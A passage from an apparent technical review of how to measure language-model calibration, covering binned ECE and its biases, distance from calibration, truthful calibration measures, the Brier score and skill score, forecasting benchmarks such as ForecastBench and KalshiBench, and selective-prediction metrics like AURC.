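In the ten-answer example, the corrected gaps are −0.040 at 0.9, −0.073 at 0.6 and 0.040 at 0.2, and their weighted average is −0.037. A true squared error can't be negative, which suggests that chance could easily account for everything in the table. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it.

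Wide bins and small samples bias binned ECE in opposite directions, so a single estimate may be too low or too high. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, but it also depends on how the confidences are distributed and on the true calibration curve, which the tester doesn't know.

### Equal-mass bins, the sweep method and smoothing

Equal-width bins work badly when most confidences are high, because nearly all the answers land in the top bin and the few in each lower bin contribute mostly noise. To avoid this, the tester can use equal-mass bins, sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into groups of the same size. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds of bin under three estimators and found less bias with equal-mass bins every time.

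Equal-size grouping is harder to apply when a language model gives many answers the same confidence. If 60% of the answers have a confidence of exactly 0.95, ten groups of equal size must split those answers arbitrarily. Hartline and colleagues break ties at random, which keeps the groups equal but spreads answers with the same confidence across several groups, each of which adds its own noise. Grouping by stated confidence seems better in that case.

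Roelofs and colleagues also propose a method called the sweep for choosing the number of bins. They assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The tester starts with two equal-mass bins, checks that the more confident one is at least as accurate, then tries three, four and so on. When accuracy first drops from one bin to the next, the tester goes back to the previous number of bins. The drop suggests that the bins have become small enough for chance to disturb the order of their accuracies.

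They tested the sweep by using it to choose the best of three methods for adjusting confidences for each of ten image classifiers. The choice agreed with their best estimate of the truth in seven cases, compared with three when they used the usual 15 equal-width bins. The correction for noise did better than the sweep when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. Researchers have begun to use the sweep on language models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 30 open-weight models.

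The assumption behind the sweep is less safe for language models than for image classifiers. Althoubi's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described above, was more often wrong when its answer probability was higher. The sweep could fail at two bins on such a model and fall back to one, which leaves only the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. The score could then be near 0 even though the model is wrong more often when its confidence is higher.

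Kernel smoothing estimates accuracy without bins. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.6, it averages all the labels, giving more weight to answers with confidences near 0.6. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls as confidence moves away from 0.6. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel and a bandwidth of 0.1, an answer at 0.7 counts about 0.61 times as much as one at 0.6, and an answer at 0.9 counts about 0.01 times as much. Repeating this at every confidence gives a smooth reliability curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew such a curve with a bandwidth of 0.1 and found that it mostly agreed with the binned diagram.

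Choosing a bandwidth raises the same problem as choosing the width of a bin. Roelofs and colleagues tested one kernel estimator that had the least bias of any estimator they compared on perfectly calibrated models, but by far the most on realistic ones. They attribute this to the particular kernel and the rule for choosing the bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE, a more recent version, removes the need to choose a bandwidth. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, it smooths the differences between label and confidence and sets the bandwidth equal to the resulting error. A simple search finds the bandwidth at which the two match.

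*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the model's scores before converting them to confidences, which also produces a quantity that a tester can estimate reliably. The tester still has to choose the amount of noise, which has the same role as the bandwidth.

### Low scores that mean little

Even a perfect estimate of ECE would miss some failures. A constant confidence equal to the base rate is calibrated, so its ECE is 0, but it can't rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In the ten-answer example, a constant confidence of 0.5 would therefore score better than the actual system, whose ECE is 0.14.

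A model's confidences can all end up close to the base rate of correct answers without anyone intending it. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this "bucket collapse" and note that Platt scaling, a common way to correct poor calibration, sometimes causes it. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve that converts raw confidences into better calibrated ones. If the raw confidences carry almost no information about correctness, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat, and every answer gets a confidence close to the base rate. Gros and Devanbu therefore also report how much the confidences improve on a constant base rate, using a score derived from the Brier score.

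*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026), another version of the benchmark paper discussed above, describes a similar risk in instruction-tuned language models, whose letter probabilities tend to cluster near 1. If a model's accuracy is also near 1, as it may be on an easy benchmark, its ECE is low even if the individual confidences are useless.

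ECE can also be low because errors in different subjects cancel, as they did earlier between easy and hard questions. In the ten-answer example, answers 5 and 6 are right, answers 7 and 8 are wrong, and all four have a confidence of 0.6. If the right answers are about history and the wrong ones about chemistry, the model is underconfident by 0.4 in history and overconfident by 0.6 in chemistry, but the gap for the four together is only 0.10. Finer bins don't separate the subjects, because the four confidences are identical. The tester has to calculate ECE for each subject, which leaves fewer answers per bin and more error from chance.

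Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) argue in *JUCAL* that neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data and underconfident on familiar ones, even after an adjustment has calibrated them on average. The usual adjustment raises or lowers all confidences together, so it can't correct both errors. This matters for safety because a user who mostly asks unusual questions would get overconfident answers from a model with an excellent ECE.

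### From 0 to 0.5 in one small step

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.5 and 500 are right, so the ECE is 0. If the confidence of every right answer then falls to 0.499 and that of every wrong answer rises to 0.501, the ECE jumps to 0.501, even though each confidence changed by only 0.001. This happens because the answers at 0.499 are all right and those at 0.501 are all wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.501 in both groups.

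*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses the mirror image of this example, with right answers moved up to 0.501 and wrong ones down to 0.499. Without binning, the ECE is then 0.499, even though the ranking has improved from chance to perfect. Binning makes the result depend on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. With fifteen equal bins, 0.499 and 0.501 fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0, but ten equal bins have an edge at 0.5 that separates them, so the ECE is about 0.5.

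Błasiok and colleagues argue that the field had many measures of miscalibration but no agreed quantity for them to approximate. They propose the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

distance = min E[ |C − C′| ], over all perfectly calibrated confidences C′

In the example with 1,000 answers, restoring every confidence to 0.5 takes an average change of 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001. In the ten-answer example, the distance is 0.14, the same as the ECE. Confidence there averages 0.64, and perfectly calibrated confidences would have to average 0.5, the base rate, so the average change must be at least 0.14. Moving each group's confidence to its accuracy achieves this minimum. ECE is never smaller than the distance, so a low ECE (measured without wide bins or sampling error) guarantees that a model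 is close to calibrated. A model with a high ECE may also be close to calibrated.

The distance is hard to use directly. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The distance also depends on which questions received which confidences, and a list of confidences and labels doesn't record that. Błasiok and colleagues construct two situations that produce identical lists but have distances of the order of 0.01 and 0.1, so no measure based on the list alone can distinguish them.

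They therefore call a measure *consistent* if it is small whenever the distance is small and large whenever the distance is large, allowing for powers such as squares and square roots. ECE is inconsistent because of the jump, and binned ECE is inconsistent because wide bins can make it small even when the distance is large. Smooth calibration error is consistent. It is the largest average of w(C) × (Z − C), where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with confidence. If w could change abruptly, this would equal ECE.

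Another consistent measure, Laplace kernel calibration error, is easy to calculate. It compares every pair of answers and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences:

√( (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Zᵢ − Cᵢ)(Zⱼ − Cⱼ) exp(−|Cᵢ − Cⱼ|) )

This gives 0.122 for the ten answers. For the 1,000 answers at 0.499 and 0.501, it gives about 0.016, while ECE gives 0.501. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the same formula with a Gaussian kernel can miss large miscalibration.

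They recommend that people who want to keep using bins shift all the edges by a random amount and add the bin width to the resulting ECE. The sum is an upper limit on the distance, apart from sampling error. With two bins, the altered example has an ECE of 0.04, but adding the bin width of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.54, which is too high to show that the distance is small.

### Lowering the score by misreporting

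A measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them. This matters when people use the score to choose or reward forecasters. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and found that the existing calibration measures are far from truthful.

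Their example uses outcomes in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the coin usually won't come up 1 exactly 50 times, and the expected gap among the forecasts of 0.5 is about 0.04. A dishonest forecaster can remove this gap. If the coin comes up 1, the forecaster says 0.5 again for the second outcome, despite knowing it will be 0. If the coin comes up 0, the forecaster says 0 for the second outcome and 0.5 for the third, despite knowing the third will be 1. The two forecasts of 0.5 in each block then have one outcome of 1 and one of 0, so the calibration error is exactly 0.

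A language model normally gets no feedback during a benchmark on whether its last answer was right, so it couldn't use this trick. Hartline and colleagues describe a trick that needs no feedback, replacing every confidence with the average confidence. This destroys the ranking of the answers, but they prove that it never raises the error under any calibration measure known before theirs, including ECE, smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. In the ten-answer example, giving every answer 0.64 leaves the ECE at 0.14. In the altered version, with answer 7 right, it cuts the ECE from 0.16 to 0.04.

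An honest forecaster who uses many different confidences can have a higher measured calibration error than one who always reports a confidence close to the base rate. Many confidences spread the answers over many small bins, each of which adds noise, while a single confidence puts them all in one large bin with little noise. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result. With n answers and m bins, honest reporting produces an error of the order of √(m/n), while a constant confidence close to the base rate produces one of the order of only √(1/n).

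Researchers have proposed several repairs since 2024. Haghtalab and colleagues leave out each forecast with probability one half, calculate smooth calibration error on the rest, and average over all possible selections. Forecasters then don't know which past errors will count, so they can't reliably offset them. Honest forecasts get within a constant factor of the best possible score. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that U-calibration, which is meant to protect people who make decisions based on the forecasts, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Leaving out forecasts at random doesn't remove that incentive.

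Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful when all the outcomes are independent and arrive together at the end, as in a typical benchmark. Their averaged two-bin error splits the answers at a confidence q, adds up C − Z on each side, squares the two totals and divides by n²:

[ (Σ over C < q of (C − Z))² + (Σ over C ≥ q of (C − Z))² ] / n²

The final score is the average over all values of q from 0 to 1. The usual squared calibration error also divides each bin's total by the size of the bin, so merging bins reduces the noise. Without that division, the expected noise is the same however the answers are grouped, so the forecaster gains nothing by regrouping them.

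The ten answers score 0.0135 on this measure, and replacing every confidence with 0.64 raises the score to 0.0196. In the altered version, replacing the confidences still helps a little, lowering the score from 0.0023 to 0.0016. This can happen because truthfulness is a guarantee about the average over possible outcomes, not about every test. A truthful calibration measure also still doesn't measure ranking. Giving every answer the base rate as its confidence scores close to 0 in a large test, since that confidence is calibrated.

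Lu and colleagues study systems that choose both an answer and a confidence, as language models usually do. Such a system can also lower its measured calibration error by picking an answer to which it assigns a lower probability. In the extreme case, a model that gives only wrong answers, each with a confidence of 0, is perfectly calibrated. Lu and colleagues' correction adds the error rate, divided by n, to a squared calibration error. This term is tiny in a large test, but it is enough to make it the best policy to choose the most likely answer and report its probability.

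They also connect misreporting with the old complaint that the number of bins can change which model looks better. They compared versions of one image classifier trained on different amounts of data, using 2,000 bins and then 5. The change in bins reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality under ordinary ECE, but not under their truthful errors. This is a practical reason to prefer a truthful measure even when nobody is trying to cheat.

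### What to state alongside an ECE

Most published results will probably keep using binned ECE because it is simple and older results used it. Readers can interpret the number only if the report gives the grouping rule: how many bins there are, whether they have equal width or equal mass, which bin includes a value on the edge, and whether the gaps were squared. The report should also give the number of answers and the number of separate questions, because ten sampled answers to each of 250 questions carry less information than single answers to 2,500 different questions.

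Müller and colleagues give 95% intervals for representative ECE values, calculated by repeatedly resampling their results. These intervals reflect random variation but don't correct the bias in ECE. A simple check on the bias is to keep the model's confidences, repeatedly generate random labels as if every confidence were exactly right, and calculate the ECE each time. The average is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would be expected to score on that test.

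Müller and colleagues also print the number of answers in each bin on their reliability diagrams, which shows where confidences cluster. Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows whether the model is overconfident overall, and a ranking measure such as AUROC quickly shows if the model gives every answer the same confidence. If the test covers several subjects, the report should give separate results for each subject with enough answers. For the ten-answer example, a minimal entry would be: ECE 0.14, grouped by exact confidence value; ten answers to ten questions; average confidence 0.64, accuracy 0.50; expected ECE under perfect calibration 0.19.

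## The Brier score

A constant confidence equal to the base rate gets a perfect ECE but not a perfect Brier score, because the Brier score compares each confidence with the label of that one answer, not with the average of a group:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (Cᵢ − Zᵢ)²

Here Cᵢ and Zᵢ are the confidence and label of answer i, out of n answers. The best score is 0, which requires a confidence of 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one. A model gets the worst score, 1, when these confidences are swapped. A constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

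For the ten-answer example, the squared differences are as follows.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Squared differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 × 0.04 | 0.08 |

The squared errors of the ten answers add up to 1.96, so the Brier score is 0.196. Answer 4, which is wrong but has a confidence of 0.9, accounts for about two fifths of the total. The Brier score doesn't use bins, so the tester doesn't have to choose them, and errors can't cancel out within a wide bin.

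### Several options, and two versions of the score

Brier defined the score for any number of options, by adding the squared differences over all of them:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (fᵢₖ − oᵢₖ)²

Here fᵢₖ is the probability of option k on question i, and oᵢₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to option A and 0.1 to each of B, C and D. If A is correct, the score is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. If B is correct, it is 0.7² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.32. The worst possible score is 2.

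On a yes-or-no question, both options have the same squared difference, so the original version gives exactly twice the score of the simpler one. The US government forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which researchers first identified "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records), used the original version, while recent AI benchmarks mostly use the simpler one. A tournament score of 0.16 is therefore equivalent to 0.08 in the simpler version. Readers can tell which version is in use from the score for a constant forecast of 0.5, which is 0.5 in the original and 0.25 in the simpler one.

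### Honest reports score best on average

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q. With probability p the answer is right and scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and scores q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report q. The term (q − p)² is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting p. When p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. This property meets Brier's aim of giving forecasters no reason to hedge, and makes the score a natural candidate for a training reward.

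The Brier score rewards honest confidence reports because it squares the error. With absolute error instead, a model that reports confidence q in an answer with probability p of being correct would have an expected score of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Lower scores are better, so the model would do best to report certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

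The logarithmic score is the other common proper scoring rule. An answer given with confidence C scores −ln(C) if it is right and −ln(1 − C) if it is wrong, and lower is again better. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when a model is confident and wrong.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
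| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The ten answers have an average logarithmic score of 0.59, against 0.69 for a constant 0.5, so they do better than the constant under both rules. The two scores can differ sharply when a model reports certainty. If a confidence of 1.00 is taken literally, the 728 Portuguese answers described earlier, all at 1.00 and four of them wrong, have a Brier score of 0.005 and an infinite logarithmic score. A tester can replace 1.00 with 0.999, which gives a logarithmic score of 0.04, or with 0.999999, which gives 0.08, but the result then depends mostly on the tester's choice of cap. Language models report round numbers such as 1.00 so often that the Brier score is the more practical of the two.

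When there are more than two options, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the correct option, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. If the model assigns 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to one wrong option, the original Brier score is 0.72. If it assigns 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of three wrong options, the score is 0.48. The logarithmic score is 0.92 in both cases.

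### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. If the answers fall into groups that each share one confidence, then

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(accₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the formula for ECE. The example has a base rate of 0.5 and three groups.

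| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | (Confidence − accuracy)² | (Accuracy − base rate)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.021 | 0.075 |

The score is 0.021 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.196.

The first part, 0.021, measures miscalibration and is the square of the RMS calibration error, 0.145. If the model had reported each group's accuracy as its confidence, this part would be 0 and the score would be 0.175.

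The second part, 0.075, is the resolution, which measures how far each group's accuracy is from the base rate. It lowers the score, so a higher value is better. Most of it comes from the two answers at 0.2, which are both wrong. The four answers at 0.6 add nothing because half of them are right, as in the whole set.

The third part, 0.25, depends only on the base rate. It is largest when half the answers are right and falls to 0 when all or none are.

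A constant confidence of 0.5 has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is the full 0.25. That is worse than the model's 0.196, although the constant confidence has a better ECE. In the altered example, where answer 7 is right, replacing every confidence with the average lowers the ECE but raises the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.242. The Brier score also separates the two calibrated models from the beginning that were both right 90% of the time. The one with a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.090, and the one that had lower confidence on its doubtful answers scores 0.032.

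Computing the Brier score doesn't require grouping answers, but splitting it into calibration, resolution and base-rate uncertainty does, and small groups distort these terms. If every answer has a different confidence, each group contains one answer and has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so resolution always equals base-rate uncertainty. The two cancel, leaving a calibration term equal to the whole Brier score, so the split adds no information.

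### The skill score

A low Brier score is easy to get when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Gros and Devanbu give the example of a rain forest where a forecaster predicts a 95% chance of rain every day. If it rains on 95% of days, the forecaster scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular day. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a constant forecast of the base rate:

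skill score = 1 − (Brier score) / (b(1 − b))

The skill score equals resolution minus miscalibration, divided by the base-rate uncertainty. A perfect model scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and a model worse than the constant forecast scores below 0. The rain-forest forecaster has a skill score of 0, while the ten-answer example scores 1 − 0.196/0.25 = 0.216, even though its Brier score is much higher (worse).

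Gros and Devanbu trained classifiers on the internal states of a small model to predict which lines of a larger model's code would need changing, and reached skill scores of about 0.2. They cite 0.05 as a score conventionally considered desirable for forecasts in other fields.

A skill score below 0 doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than an ignorant guesser, because the base rate it is compared with is known only after the test. Using the test results this way also makes the skill score not quite proper. In a test of two answers, the score exists only if exactly one is right, since otherwise the formula divides by 0. A model whose answers have independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being right would then do best to report 0.86 and 0.14, which are the probabilities given that exactly one is right. The incentive to misreport shrinks as the test gets larger.

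### What one number leaves out

Two models can have the same Brier score and opposite faults. Suppose each gets half its answers right. The first gives half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and is perfectly calibrated. The second gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.4. Both score 0.16. The second model ranks its answers perfectly, so a simple adjustment of its confidences would bring its score to 0. The first model can improve only by learning more about the questions. A tester who sees only the score can't tell which change a model needs. A model that gets more answers right also usually has a lower score.

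The Brier score is also not very sensitive to overconfidence when errors are rare, even if they are harmful. Suppose a model reports 0.999 for answers that are right 99% of the time. It understates the risk of error by a factor of ten, which matters a great deal if the answers are drug doses. But its expected Brier score is 0.00998, compared with 0.0099 if it reported 0.99, a difference that most published tables would round away. Its expected logarithmic score is a quarter higher, at 0.070 instead of 0.056.

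The Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. Nobody can expect to score below 0.25 on fair coin tosses, but anyone can score close to 0 by predicting that the sun will rise. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races. Superforecasters have had the same score on an AI benchmark, but this doesn't show that they did equally well on both, because the questions were different.

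The Senate figures also show how noisy a small test is. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, published them with Alaska still undecided. If Mary Peltola wins there, its forecasters will score 0.086 and the betting market Polymarket 0.101. If Dan Sullivan wins, they will score 0.108 and 0.130. This one race would change either score by more than the 0.015 gap between them under a Peltola win. The gap would grow only to 0.022 under a Sullivan win, because both had favoured Peltola. Scores from the same questions are therefore easier to compare than scores from different ones.

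### Scoring forecasts of real events

Forecasting suits the Brier score well. Each question has a clear outcome, so no judge model has to decide whether an answer is right. A model also can't have memorized an outcome that hasn't happened yet, which is why, according to the research group Epoch AI, the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench has no risk of contamination from training data.

Tests on past events are weaker, because a system with web search may find an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already been decided, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results, and even that small share could account for the 0.003 difference between the scores.

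KalshiBench falls between these two kinds of test. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market where people bet on events. The outcomes were known by the time of the test, but they dated from October and November 2025, after every model's stated training cutoff. The questions covered subjects including sport, politics and entertainment, and 40% of the outcomes were "yes". Each model had to reason, answer yes or no, and give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". Always forecasting the 40% base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

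| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | "No" answers | Confidences below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

Nel concludes that only Claude did better than the base rate, and that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse. The last two columns cast doubt on both conclusions. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 numbers was below 50. It apparently gave its confidence in the answer it had chosen, and Nel scored that number as the probability of "yes". A correct "no" given with a confidence of 95 would then be scored as a very bad forecast. Three other models seem to have done the same on many questions.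 Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers.

The published averages allow a rough correction for GPT-5.2. If its numbers were confidences in its own answers, its Brier score was about 0.25 rather than 0.433, close to the base-rate forecast's score. It was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. But the test doesn't show that its calibration was exceptionally bad, or that reasoning was the cause.

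Splitting Claude's Brier score of 0.227 with Nel's ten bins gives about 0.020 for miscalibration, 0.034 for resolution and 0.241 for base-rate uncertainty. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to about 0.207, so Claude's main weakness was that it couldn't tell very well which events would happen.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which poses 500 new questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half the questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction platforms. A program uses public data to generate the other half, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date.

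New models and the superforecasters have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the score the market price would have earned. On the data questions, it fits a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101.

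The institute now converts these scores to a percentage, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as 1 minus the square root of the Brier score. A constant 0.5 gets 50%, perfect foresight gets 100%, and the ten-answer example would get 55.7%. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, so the paper calls it strictly proper. As a reader pointed out in a comment, however, on a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which isn't proper. The resulting incentive to exaggerate should be negligible over hundreds of questions. On the new scale, a straight-line trend has models catching up with superforecasters in May 2027 instead of March.

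Models caught up sooner than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. These systems do more than prompt a single model. Cassi's, for example, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

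A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equality, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human result from two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

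Scores on the market questions are also harder to interpret because many entrants see the market's price in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant submitting that price unchanged would have scored an index of 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than the copied price. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, so most of their apparent ability came from the market. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market, but that comparison uses a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

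Dominus also shows why index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round with known outcomes, and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds this difference to the market's average score on all its questions, which was 0.0769 in August. The result is a score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. The index had been 80.3 in April. It fell because newer questions had raised the market's average, though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts.

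A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the adjustment, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, using Metaculus's own scoring rule rather than the Brier score. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), whereas the professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

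These results may not carry over to other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but reports that about a year earlier it did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both people and AI are also weaker at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss is compatible with good calibration, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A good average score over sport, politics and economics could easily hide this kind of error.

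## Selective prediction

Selective prediction uses a model's confidence in an answer to decide whether to show that answer to the user. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it abstains, for example by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining, so the same model can be used with a low threshold for a pub quiz and a higher one for questions about medication, where a wrong answer could cause harm.

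*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes selective prediction by its coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Selective risk means little without coverage, because a system that answers only one question in a thousand and gets it right has a selective risk of 0.

In the ten-answer example, only three thresholds give different results.

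| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 halves the error rate, but it leaves six questions unanswered, including two the model had right.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew one for an image classifier with 100 categories. The classifier was wrong 29% of the time when it answered everything, and about 6% of the time when it answered only the more confident half. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report a similar pattern for language models that check scientific claims against evidence. Accuracy differed little among their six models, but abstaining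 on low-confidence claims cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage.

Someone running a system usually needs only one point on the curve. A clinic whose staff can review 30% of cases needs to know the risk at 70% coverage. An organization with a target risk, the highest error rate it will accept, needs to know the coverage at that risk. In the example, a target risk of 0.4 allows 0.8 coverage, and a target risk of 0.3 allows 0.4 coverage. No threshold meets a target of 0.2, because a quarter of the answers with confidence 0.9 are wrong and a threshold can't separate answers with the same confidence.

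### The area under the curve

A method that does well at 70% coverage may do badly at 30%, so researchers who compare methods usually want a summary of the whole curve. The most common one is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) both calculate it for language models as

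AURC = (1/n) Σₖ R(k)

R(k) is the error rate among the k most confident answers, for k from 1 to n. Lower is better. In the ten-answer example, four answers tie for the highest confidence. If the tester breaks ties at random, the expected error rate is 0.25 for each k from 1 to 4. It rises to 0.300, 0.333, 0.357 and 0.375 as the answers with confidence 0.6 are added, then to 0.444 and 0.500 with the last two. The average over all ten values of k is 0.331.

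A random order would give 0.5, the overall error rate. A perfect order, with all five right answers first, would give 0.177. Even a perfect order can't reach 0, because a system that eventually answers every question must include its wrong answers.

The AURC here depends a good deal on how ties are treated. If a program keeps the answers in the order of the original table, where the right answers happen to come first in each tied group, the AURC is 0.222. If the wrong answers come first, it is 0.473. The formula in Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, adds each tied group as a whole and gives 0.350. Language models tend to state the same few confidences, so an AURC for stated confidence is hard to interpret without the rule for ties.

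AUROC, the measure of ranking introduced earlier, counts a tie as half. The five right and five wrong answers in the example form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and the same confidence in 7, so the AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78. Unlike AURC, AUROC does not reflect how often the model is right.

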